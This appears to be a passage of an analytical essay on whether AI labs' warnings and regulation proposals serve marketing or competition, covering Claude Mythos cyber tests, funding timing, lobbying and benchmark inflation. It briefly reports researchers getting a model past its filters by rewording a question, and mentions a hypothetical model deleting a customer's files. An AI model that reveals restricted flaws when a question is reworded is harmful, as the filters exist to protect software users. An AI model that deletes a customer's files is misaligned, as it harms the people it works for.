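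Security experts disagreed about whether that trust was deserved. Simon Willison, an independent developer, accepted the need for limits on access in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security, called the project "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and found it suspicious that software makers had patched so few of them.

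Other sceptics relied on a test by Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company with a competing security system. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small, cheap models the piece of code that contained one of Anthropic's showcase flaws, and all eight found it. However, Mythos had searched whole programs, and choosing the right piece of code is a large part of the work. When Fort later showed six models the repaired code three times each, only one recognised every time that the flaw was gone. Finding the original flaw is weak evidence of a model's skill if it also reports the flaw in repaired code.

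*Against credulous AI hype* raised a more damaging objection, using Anthropic's own figures. In one exploit test, Mythos fully succeeded 72% of the time, but it nearly always used the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed them, the success rate fell to 4.4%.

### What the tests found

The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. In three of ten attempts, it also took over a simulated company network, which no earlier model had done and which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. But nobody was defending the network, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether Mythos could break into a well-defended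 system.

Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May a newer version of the model took over the same network in six of ten attempts and completed a second simulation in three of ten.

Much of the dispute came from treating two skills as one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of them on building exploits. It put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which some sceptics considered just as good, was two or three months ahead.

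Epoch was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations recorded serious vulnerabilities at well over three times their 2025 rate, but Anthropic had paid for a lot of extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, which is among the most heavily checked software in the world, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. So Schneier may have been partly right about finding flaws, while Anthropic was right about attacks.

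Anthropic said in a 22 May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that software makers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to them. Patching was slow because many of the people who maintain free software are volunteers, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. By then, reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos rated as serious. About 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

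Independent tests largely supported the main capability claim, though a true claim can still be an advertisement. The tests also don't settle whether Anthropic needed to hold the model back, because they can't show what attackers would have done with it.

### The models go on sale, and off again

Anthropic said in April that it hoped to sell models of this class once it had better safeguards. In its May update, it wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Less than three weeks later, it released two successors, Mythos 5 to selected users and Fable 5 to everyone. Fable 5 had the same abilities as Mythos 5 but more filters. Either the safeguards improved very quickly or Anthropic changed its mind about how strong they needed to be.

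Roytburg (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* that Amazon's researchers reportedly got Fable to reveal software flaws by rewording a question, and took the finding to the White House. The US order against foreign users followed, and Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic argued that the flaws were minor and that GPT-5.5 could find them without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter that also called the ability to find such flaws normal.

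In April, Anthropic stressed how unusual its model was, but in June it had good reason to tell officials that a model's behaviour was ordinary. Both statements can be true, because finding a few minor flaws is much easier than building the attacks that worried the company in April. But officials who had heard the first message may have found the second less reassuring. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government relaxed its controls after about two weeks, and that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future models before release.

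### What investors say

In September 2026, as Anthropic's share sale approached, the researcher Jacob Coxon left the company after four months and warned that AI could soon destroy humanity. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote. His warning drew 142 million views on X, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic's head of alignment science, who stayed in his job, agreed with the warning and put the odds of AI killing humanity within ten years at more than 10%.

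Some people in finance thought warnings of danger might work as advertising. In Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said that investors cared mostly about revenue, but that the attention was welcome. "That's what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow," he said, referring to the meetings at which a company pitches its shares. Axios also explained that danger could increase sales, because companies and governments threatened by AI have to buy AI to defend themselves. This makes sense for hacking but much less sense for extinction, because customers can't buy protection from that.

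S&P analyst Naveen Sarma answered "No" when asked whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse. If he is right, talk of doom neither scares investors away nor raises the share price.

Others worried about how governments would react. The investor Paul Kedrosky told Axios that some feared the White House would take a stake in the company and dilute their shares. After the June shutdown, the technology analyst David Linthicum told Roytburg that anyone who spends trillions on something powerful enough to scare people should expect the government to step in. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, was more concerned about an ordinary blunder, like the faulty update that wiped out much of the market value of the security company CrowdStrike. By then public fear was itself a business risk, and Anthropic planned to list it in its prospectus, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly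 Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash*.

These are the opinions of a handful of people, and customers may respond differently. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that many companies were questioning their AI bills when Anthropic filed its draft prospectus in June. A company may try a model because of a frightening announcement, but it probably won't keep paying for one that doesn't help.

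### Warnings and funding rounds

It's easy to find a warning close to a funding round.

| Warning | Money |
|---|---|
| OpenAI holds back GPT-2, February 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI, July 2019 |
| Lab leaders sign the extinction statement, May 2023 | Anthropic announces $450 million in funding, one week earlier |
| Anthropic holds back Mythos, April 2026 | Anthropic raises $65 billion, May 2026 |
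| Anthropic and OpenAI publish essays on self-improving AI, June 2026 | Both disclose draft prospectuses, June 2026 |

The rise in Anthropic's valuation looks especially suspicious. In December 2025 the company was in talks with investors at a valuation of $300 billion, according to Fortune (2025). The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* puts the valuation at $965 billion by late May 2026, seven weeks after the Mythos announcement.

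But a more capable AI model could explain both the warning and the valuation, because it can raise new concerns at the lab while also attracting investors. Anthropic's revenue was also growing very fast, and its valuation had already nearly tripled between March and September 2025, from $61.5 billion to $183 billion, well before Mythos existed. And because labs warn often and raise money often, almost any funding round will fall near a warning. Nvidia became the world's most valuable company even though its chief executive calls doom talk unhelpful.

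A company could still time a warning to suit a share sale. Showing that it did would take evidence about the decision, such as internal messages or a launch date that moved for no technical reason.

### Warnings that came before the products

Several lab leaders were worried about AI long before they had AI products to sell. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, called AI his number one risk for the century in a 2011 interview, when the company was about a year old. In February 2015, ten months before he helped launch OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic, Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on how AI systems could cause accidents.

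These warnings can't have begun as advertisements for ChatGPT or Claude, but they did help to raise money. Elon Musk initially backed OpenAI partly because he was afraid of what Google might build. He wanted somebody he trusted to deal with the danger, and didn't need to infer from it that the company would be profitable. A warning can therefore attract money by appealing to a funder's conscience, which works best when the funder believes the speaker is sincere.

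Newport doubts that a lab that believed its own warnings would keep building AI. He argues that labs that believe the warnings are morally obliged to stop and to try to stop everyone else, and that labs that don't believe them are frightening millions of people for profit. But the labs may believe, as they say, that AI is dangerous and that somebody worse will build it if they don't. This reasoning is convenient for them and may be a poor excuse, but they could still sincerely believe it.

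Warnings have also harmed the labs. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* reported, citing a criminal complaint, that in April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house and then threatened to kill everyone at OpenAI's headquarters. Altman asked people to de-escalate, but also wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were "justified", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). By September, according to Axios, the labs were panicking about public hostility. This doesn't prove that the warnings were sincere, since an advertising campaign can also backfire. Harm to a company is evidence of its motive only if the company expected it. Anthropic must have expected some harm when it held back Mythos, although a limited release would also suit a company that was short of computing power.

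In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay about how AI could improve health, wealth and government, Amodei explained why he usually focused on risks. He thought he could make the most difference there, because markets would deliver many of the benefits anyway, while avoiding the dangers depended on what people did. He also disliked the grandiose, science-fiction way some people described the future, and thought that praise for AI's benefits from an AI company could sound like propaganda.

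The last reason shows that Amodei knew a chief executive who talks about danger is easier to believe than one who talks about miracles, and that he chose his emphasis partly because of this. A sincere person seeking a fair hearing would do the same, as would a good salesman. It's also odd that a man accused of using doom as marketing published such a long essay on AI's benefits just as Anthropic was becoming a serious business.

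### How to tell an advertisement from a fear

The kind of danger a company describes is one clue to whether it would have given the same warning without the profit. A warning that a model is too good at hacking makes the product look impressive, but a report that its safeguards are too weak or that it deleted a customer's files does not. A company that only wanted to advertise would publish many warnings of the first kind and as few of the others as possible.

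The timing of warnings could also help distinguish sincere concern from advertising, if someone looked at every warning rather than only the suspicious ones. Warnings that follow test results, including results from a competitor's model, fit sincere concern better than warnings that peak before each funding round and fade afterwards, which look more like advertising. Outsiders can see whether the labs that called for a slowdown in the autumn of 2026 keep doing so now that Anthropic has its funding.

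Decisions about release are harder to fake than warnings. A lab that was truly worried could say in advance what its safeguards must achieve, let outsiders test them, and wait for the result even if a competitor launched first. For Mythos, Anthropic named its condition for release in April but not a score that would satisfy it, so nobody outside the company could tell whether Fable had passed.

Whether warnings help sales is a separate question, and one that is easier to answer. Anthropic's shares now trade every day, so economists can measure how the price moves after an unexpected warning, provided no new model or sales figure comes out at the same time. Researchers could also show two groups of corporate buyers the same product description and add a warning for only one group. If the warning doesn't make those buyers willing to pay more, it fails as advertising, although executives might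 still use it because they believe it works.

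## Are calls for regulation a way to shut out competitors?

A company has a reason to ask for rules that it expects to hurt its rivals more than itself. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry shapes rules to serve its own interests. The industry may want strict rules that keep newcomers out or weak rules that barely restrict it. The AI companies' actions in Sacramento, Brussels and Washington look more like an effort to get weak rules, though critics usually accuse them of wanting strict ones.

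### How a company can profit from a rule it has to obey

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally seek out regulation and get governments to run it for their benefit. A government can do things for an industry that the industry can't do for itself, such as forbid new firms to enter. Stigler thought industries succeed at this because each firm gains enough to pay for lobbying, while each voter loses too little as a consumer to look into it.

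AI is a likely candidate for regulatory capture. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), lawmakers who know they don't understand a technology seek advice from people who do, and the dominant companies that provide that advice have interests of their own.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a related strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A firm can gain from an expense it also has to pay if the expense hurts its competitors more. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety law costs every AI company $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales, but 25% for a start-up with $40 million in sales, which would probably close. If five such start-ups close, and the large company picks up half of their $200 million in sales at a 20% profit, it earns an extra $20 million, which more than covers the $10 million it spends on compliance.

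Such a law still needs a respectable argument. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle recalled the campaigns to ban Sunday sales of alcohol in the American South. Baptists wanted the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted it because it closed the legal shops for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a reason they could state in public, and the two groups never had to meet. The bootleggers' profits had no bearing on whether the Baptists were right about drinking.

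### The accusation

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's image to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He accepted that some people sincerely fear AI, but described the chief executives who ask for regulation as bootleggers. He wrote that they hoped to form "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from competition by start-ups and open-source software.

In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He worried mainly about open models, which anyone can download. He thought that if regulators became convinced AI could end the world, they would restrict these models and leave a few companies in control of the technology.

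As the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. He has repeated the accusation since. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported that he suggested Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had been "orchestrated". According to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), Sacks also described Amodei's November 2026 proposal for new legislation as regulatory capture.

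Some people who want strict regulation share part of the suspicion, though their positions don't require the labs to be insincere. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thought President Trump was foolish to reject regulation, but didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

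### Who is exempt

Anthropic's main reply is that the laws it supports exempt small companies. California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold. Both laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. This kind of exemption reverses the result in the example above, because the start-ups pay nothing and keep their customers while the large company is $10 million worse off.

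This is a good answer to the claim that these two laws keep start-ups out, but it only partly answers LeCun. Many start-ups never train a large model and build on open ones from companies such as Meta. If a law made Meta liable for whatever people did with a downloaded model, Meta might stop giving its models away, and the start-ups would suffer even though the law exempted them. SB 53 does little to discourage open releases because it mostly requires companies to publish and report things, but a liability law could discourage them much more.

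Exemptions for small companies also weaken a law, because a small company could build a dangerous model. And they don't stop large companies from using rules against one another. Every frontier lab that competes with Anthropic for the biggest customers is far above the revenue threshold or belongs to a company that is, so the exemptions don't cover it.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator but doubts that technology companies are the main danger, because in recent decades they have seldom lobbied for new barriers against competitors. It expects many other groups whose income AI threatens, including lawyers, universities and the healthcare industry, to pressure a regulator. For example, a rule that stopped AI models from giving legal advice would protect lawyers from AI companies.

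### Why ask the government for permission to slow down?

Sacks also argues that if the labs think they are moving too fast, they can slow down without any help from Washington, as Bolt (2026) reported in September in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. A company that asks for a law when it could slow down on its own may want the law for some other reason.

Amodei argues that one company's restraint achieves little. He wrote that even if most labs operate safely, a single unsafe one can endanger everybody (reported in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). A company might be willing to spend time on safety if its rivals had to do the same, but not if they could use that time to overtake it. On this view, the company wants a rule because it would bind everyone, including the company itself.

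*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) offers some theoretical support for this. It models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it. When suitable safety standards applied to both, the resulting system was safer and performed better than with no regulation, because each company could rely on the other's effort. Weak standards for the specialist alone could make the system less safe. The two companies in the model are partners, while rival labs would gain from each other's failures, so these results apply only partly to rivals.

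Anthropic now voluntarily waits 14 days before letting a new model work on improving its successors, and Amodei has suggested that the law should require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. A company that fears losing its lead would behave this way whether it cared about safety or profit.

Whether a legal slowdown would protect Anthropic's lead depends on its design, and Amodei has proposed two kinds. A cap on how fast the whole industry may advance would tend to keep the companies in their present order, which benefits the leader. A waiting period that starts when a model is much more capable than earlier ones would restrict the leader first and give the others time to catch up.

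### OpenAI asks for licences

On 16 May 2023, Altman proposed to a US Senate subcommittee an agency that could grant and revoke licences for AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities". He asked senators not to burden start-ups and open-source projects. Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever pleading with Congress to regulate them before.

Eight days later, in London, Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, which European lawmakers were then finishing. He took this back within two days. In June *Time* published a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials in 2022. In it, the company argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself a "high-risk" system, a label that would have brought strict legal duties. The version of the act that the European Parliament approved in June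 2023 didn't treat general-purpose models as high-risk by nature, but it put other duties on their developers.

These positions can be reconciled, because the paper was about a model that OpenAI was already selling, and Altman wanted licences for more powerful ones. But OpenAI was much keener on the licensing agency, which was only an idea, than on the AI Act, which was about to become law.

By 2025 OpenAI no longer wanted licences either. In March it asked the Trump administration to shield AI developers from state laws in return for cooperating voluntarily with federal testers. In May Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for independent testing before release, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). OpenAI also told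 reporters that it had talked with competitors about pausing development.

If OpenAI had wanted licences as a barrier to entry, its change of mind in 2025 is hard to explain. It was the best-known AI company in the world, many new competitors were raising money, and a licensing system would have protected it more than ever. Its positions fit the politics of the moment better than they fit that motive. In 2023 ChatGPT had alarmed senators, in 2025 the White House wanted to remove rules, and in 2026 the public was turning against the industry. Altman may have sincerely changed his mind each time, but someone who wanted to please each audience would have said much the same.

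### Two bills in California

SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so start-ups were mostly exempt. Developers of covered models would have had to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and they could have been sued if they were to blame for a catastrophe it caused. If the simplest version of the capture theory were right, the largest companies should have welcomed the bill.

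OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle such risks and that the bill could drive companies out of California. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported it. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) lists Anthropic among the opponents, but Anthropic's position changed. In July 2024 it refused to support the bill unless the legislature changed it. Lawmakers then dropped a proposed new state office and much of the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. In August Anthropic wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it, partly because a law that covered only the most expensive models might give the public a false sense of security.

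SB 53 followed in 2025 and required much less. Anthropic endorsed it before Newsom signed it. OpenAI didn't endorse it, and in August 2025 asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had already signed up to similar federal or European ones.

Anthropic was already publishing a safety framework and reports on its models when it endorsed SB 53, so it had to do very little to comply. A competitor that published less would have had more to do. This is the best argument that Anthropic used regulation to raise its rivals' costs, and those rivals are very large companies. But the endorsement fits a sincere motive equally well, because a company that thinks its own practices are good would also want a law that made everyone adopt them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei described getting others to copy Anthropic's practices as the purpose of the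 company.

The labs also don't lobby as a group, which a cartel would need to do. Massachusetts senators have proposed that large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that the companies are divided over the proposal.

### The bill Anthropic showed to Congress

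Anthropic had been calling publicly for federal legislation since at least June 2026, when Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wanted mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing congressional offices. A month and a half later, Amodei set out five principles for legislation.

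| | Draft bill, published in October | Amodei's principles, November |
|---|---|---|
| When officials could stop a model | An imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control | An unacceptable risk to the public |
| Who would decide | A federal court, after the Commerce Department petitioned it | The government, through a defined administrative process |
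| What they could stop | Release or use | Release, and also training and use inside the company |
| Who would test models | Evaluators who certified themselves | Government agencies, or organisations that they license |
| Pace of development | No general limit | A waiting period before a much stronger model helps build the next, and limits on the industry's speed |

Safety advocates were furious about the draft and compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found Anthropic's draft weaker in two main ways. The FRONTIER Act sets standards for evaluators, but the draft had none. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer labs the cheapest and least bothersome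 audits. The draft also required the court to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft didn't mention the harm that leaving the model on sale could do.

Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, such as SB 53. But the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and it would not let the Commerce Department set standards for what counts as safe. If the risks grew, Congress would have to pass another law. Hashim did say the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and AI that does AI research.

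Very little in this draft would hurt a start-up or a rival lab, because it would make audits cheap and models hard to block for every developer. The draft looks like protection against the government. In June a government order had led Anthropic to shut down its two newest models. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, concluded that the company worried more about rules being enforced against itself than about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone. Under the draft, Commerce was the only agency that could suspend a model, and it had to persuade a judge first. After the June order, a company might want those limits even if it also wanted strong safety rules.

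Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft in comments quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the company had turned its June proposals into legal language because congressional offices asked to see it, and that some ideas, including those on pacing, were too new to include. He also admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Mowshowitz replied that the first text a company circulates shows lawmakers what it would settle for.

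His point matters because Anthropic was addressing Congress both in private and in public. In private, it offered lawmakers a bill that its allies in the safety community would have disliked, and they found out only because of the leak. The November principles fix several of the faults those allies had complained about. The company may have listened, or Amodei may have been describing an ideal while the lobbyists kept working on something weaker. A revised bill would show which, because it would specify whether evaluators need a licence and whether a court or an agency can stop a model.

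### When capture means weak rules

People who study AI policy have mostly worried about companies weakening rules. Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals at the expense of others. Agenda-setting, or influencing which issues lawmakers discuss, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, lobbying and other advocacy in 13, and influence over academic research in 10. The study reports expert opinion and didn't measure how often companies succeeded.

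In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argued that companies can use safety work to avoid oversight. A company that develops its own evaluations and alignment methods (ways of making a model behave as its makers intend) can present them to officials as proof that the problem is under control. Officials may then adopt the company's voluntary standards in place of binding rules. Companies can also use privacy technology to argue that existing data laws don't apply to them. On this account, a lab that constantly warns of danger may still face less regulation because it also offers officials its own methods for addressing that danger.

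Yew and Judge's argument explains Anthropic's draft bill better than Andreessen's does. But its weakness is that almost any safety work could serve the purpose they describe. A test for dangerous capabilities may find them and also give the company an excuse. To show that the excuse mattered, someone would have to find a rule that officials softened because of it.

Evidence of that kind is hard to get. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals, looking for one form of capture, in which companies overwhelm officials with technical material. If this were happening, comments from businesses should have contained more of that material than other comments. They offered less evidence than others of the same length, while comments from universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research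 and law. The finding covers only written comments, and private meetings leave no such record. Tran and colleagues also repeat the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule matching what one group wanted isn't by itself proof that the group captured it.

### Who gains when lawmakers relax

Andreessen, LeCun and Sacks each had something to gain from less regulation. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI start-ups. LeCun worked for Meta, which was giving its models away and stood to lose from rules on open release. Sacks is a venture capitalist as well as an adviser to the president. None of this makes them wrong, but their reassurance deserves the same scrutiny as Anthropic's warnings.

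Meta has acted in line with its interests. In July 2025 it refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta's refusal gave investors and customers no hint that the company feared its own models.

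Export rules matter most to Nvidia. Amodei wants the United States to block sales of advanced chips to China, and his November principles pair limits on AI at home with strong controls abroad. In 2025 Nvidia dismissed Anthropic's account of how smugglers got its chips into China as "tall tales". In June of that year Jensen Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and accused him of believing that AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Nvidia had reason to play down the danger whatever Huang privately thought, so a listener can learn very little from his calm. Nvidia has since bought shares in Anthropic, which gives it a stake in both sides of the argument.

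Microsoft's position is less clear. It supported licensing for the most powerful models in 2023, and its leaders joined the calls for limits in late 2026. But in June 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta were urging the Senate to pass a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. That month Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, criticised the ban and said that good regulation could speed up progress. Amodei also opposed the ban, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1.

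The Trump administration also has an interest in keeping the public calm about AI, because spending on it has driven much of America's recent economic growth. ABC News reported that Trump has called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. Sacks said of the fears, "I think this is becoming a panic," in an interview covered by CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. If voters dismiss the fears, the government faces less pressure to act, and the AI boom is at less risk.

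### Money in the midterms

Both camps paid to influence the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that supports a single set of light national AI rules in place of state laws, raised $125 million in 2025. Its largest backers were Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who donated personally, as did his wife. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. By February 2026, Meta had put about $65 million into its own political groups, which focused on state elections.

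Anthropic gave $20 million that month to Public First Action, which supports candidates of both parties who favour AI safeguards. In its prospectus, the company says it will probably keep making political contributions and warns investors that the rules it supports could "slow our growth relative to competitors" (quoted by Lansing). Companies have to list risks in a prospectus, so the warning doesn't prove that Anthropic is sacrificing growth to support these rules.

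Early political spending therefore favored fewer state rules by more than nine dollars to one. The richest AI companies and their investors spent most of their political money opposing such rules, which is evidence against the idea that calls for regulation were mainly a scheme by those companies to protect themselves. OpenAI was on both sides, as its president had helped pay for the campaign against state AI laws and its chief executive was asking governments for limits in the autumn.

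## How far can claims about what a model can do be trusted?

When outsiders can use a model, they can check claims about it more easily than they can check the company's motives, so they usually catch plainly false claims quickly. The claims that mislead people for longer tend to be accurate ones, such as a score that the model did achieve, but on a test the company chose and under conditions that few customers will reproduce.

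### How an accurate number can mislead

Most scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with agreed answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The top five averaged 86% on a measure of consistency, which counted a model as right only if it succeeded on repeated tries and on close variants of the question.

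Both figures can describe the same model. If a model has a 97% chance of answering any question correctly and its mistakes fall at random, it will get five attempts in a row right about 86% of the time (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86). (Five is an illustration, not the number the researchers used.) If the model instead failed the same 3% of questions every time, it would score 97% however often anyone asked. The drop to 86% therefore suggests that the mistakes are scattered, or that small changes of wording cause errors. Scattered mistakes are hard to plan around, and a model with a 97% chance of getting each step right will complete 20 steps in a row only about 54% of the time.

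Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and obscure its worst. An investor wondering what AI will do in two years may care more about the best performance, but a customer who wants to leave the model unattended needs to know how badly it can perform.

Best-of-many scoring raises a model's score by giving it several attempts at each question and counting the question as correct if any attempt succeeds. A model that is right 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. This is a fair measure when answers are easy to check, as when a computer program has to pass a set of tests, but a bad one for medical advice, because the patient can't tell which of the ten answers is right.

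The choice of questions can raise or lower a score. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Google's test, so a text-only test would probably have made the model look more reliable. But Kelly and colleagues built their questions from ones that some model had got wrong, which makes models look worse than a random sample of easy questions would. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of vision, uses its final filter only to keep the questions hard for the models being evaluated. A low score on such a test shows that a weakness exists, but not that users will often run into it.

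Companies can also raise a model's score by using more computing. In December 2024 OpenAI announced results for o3, a model it had not yet released, on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI. The model scored 76%, or 88% with 172 times as much computing. The o3 that customers could buy four months later was a different version. It scored 53% on its medium setting when tested by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI. In April 2025 Meta likewise advertised the ranking of a version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for conversation. The version people could download ranked far lower.

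Comparisons between models are fair only if both are tested in the same way. When Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it advertised a score of 90.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 86.4% for GPT-4. Gemini had produced 32 answers to each question for that score, while GPT-4 had produced one. With one answer per question, Gemini scored 83.7%, below GPT-4's 86.4%. Google's technical report included all of these figures, but the announcement used the pair that favored Gemini.

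Anthropic's latest comparison with OpenAI has a milder form of the same weakness. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, its best public model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic ran Claude in its best internal setup and OpenAI's models in publicly available setups. That difference could account for some or all of the three-point lead.

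Finally, test questions leak onto web pages, and a model trained on those pages can score well from memory. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, wrote new school arithmetic problems to match a popular public test. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, though the leading models scored about the same on both.

### Words with two meanings

Companies can also mislead through their choice of words. Many words have several related meanings, which linguists call polysemy. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, call this innocent in ordinary conversation but strategic when a speaker gains by giving different audiences different meanings, or by being able to deny one of the meanings later. In AI, they call this practice "glosslighting". A company uses a familiar word in a narrow technical sense, lets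 the public understand it in the more impressive everyday sense, and says it meant the technical one if anyone objects.

"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models", a well-known paper by Wei and colleagues, showed that models did better on hard problems if they first wrote out intermediate steps. Despite its title, the paper left open whether the models were actually reasoning. Companies now sell "reasoning models". An engineer may take the phrase to mean a model that writes out steps before it answers, while a customer may take it to mean a model that thinks.

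The meaning of "superintelligence" has drifted further. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field, and the safety community mostly still uses it that way. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised "personal superintelligence" that would help people reach their goals and be better friends. This could sound like a plan to build the most powerful technology in history to investors and a helpful app to users.

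These misunderstandings can arise without anyone intending them. LaCroix and colleagues hold speakers responsible for misunderstandings they could have foreseen, even if they added a footnote or scare quotes. They also cite marketing research which found that people who know less about AI are more open to using it, so a company may lose sales by explaining its product clearly. As with the vague warnings described earlier, each audience can give an ambiguous word the meaning it prefers.

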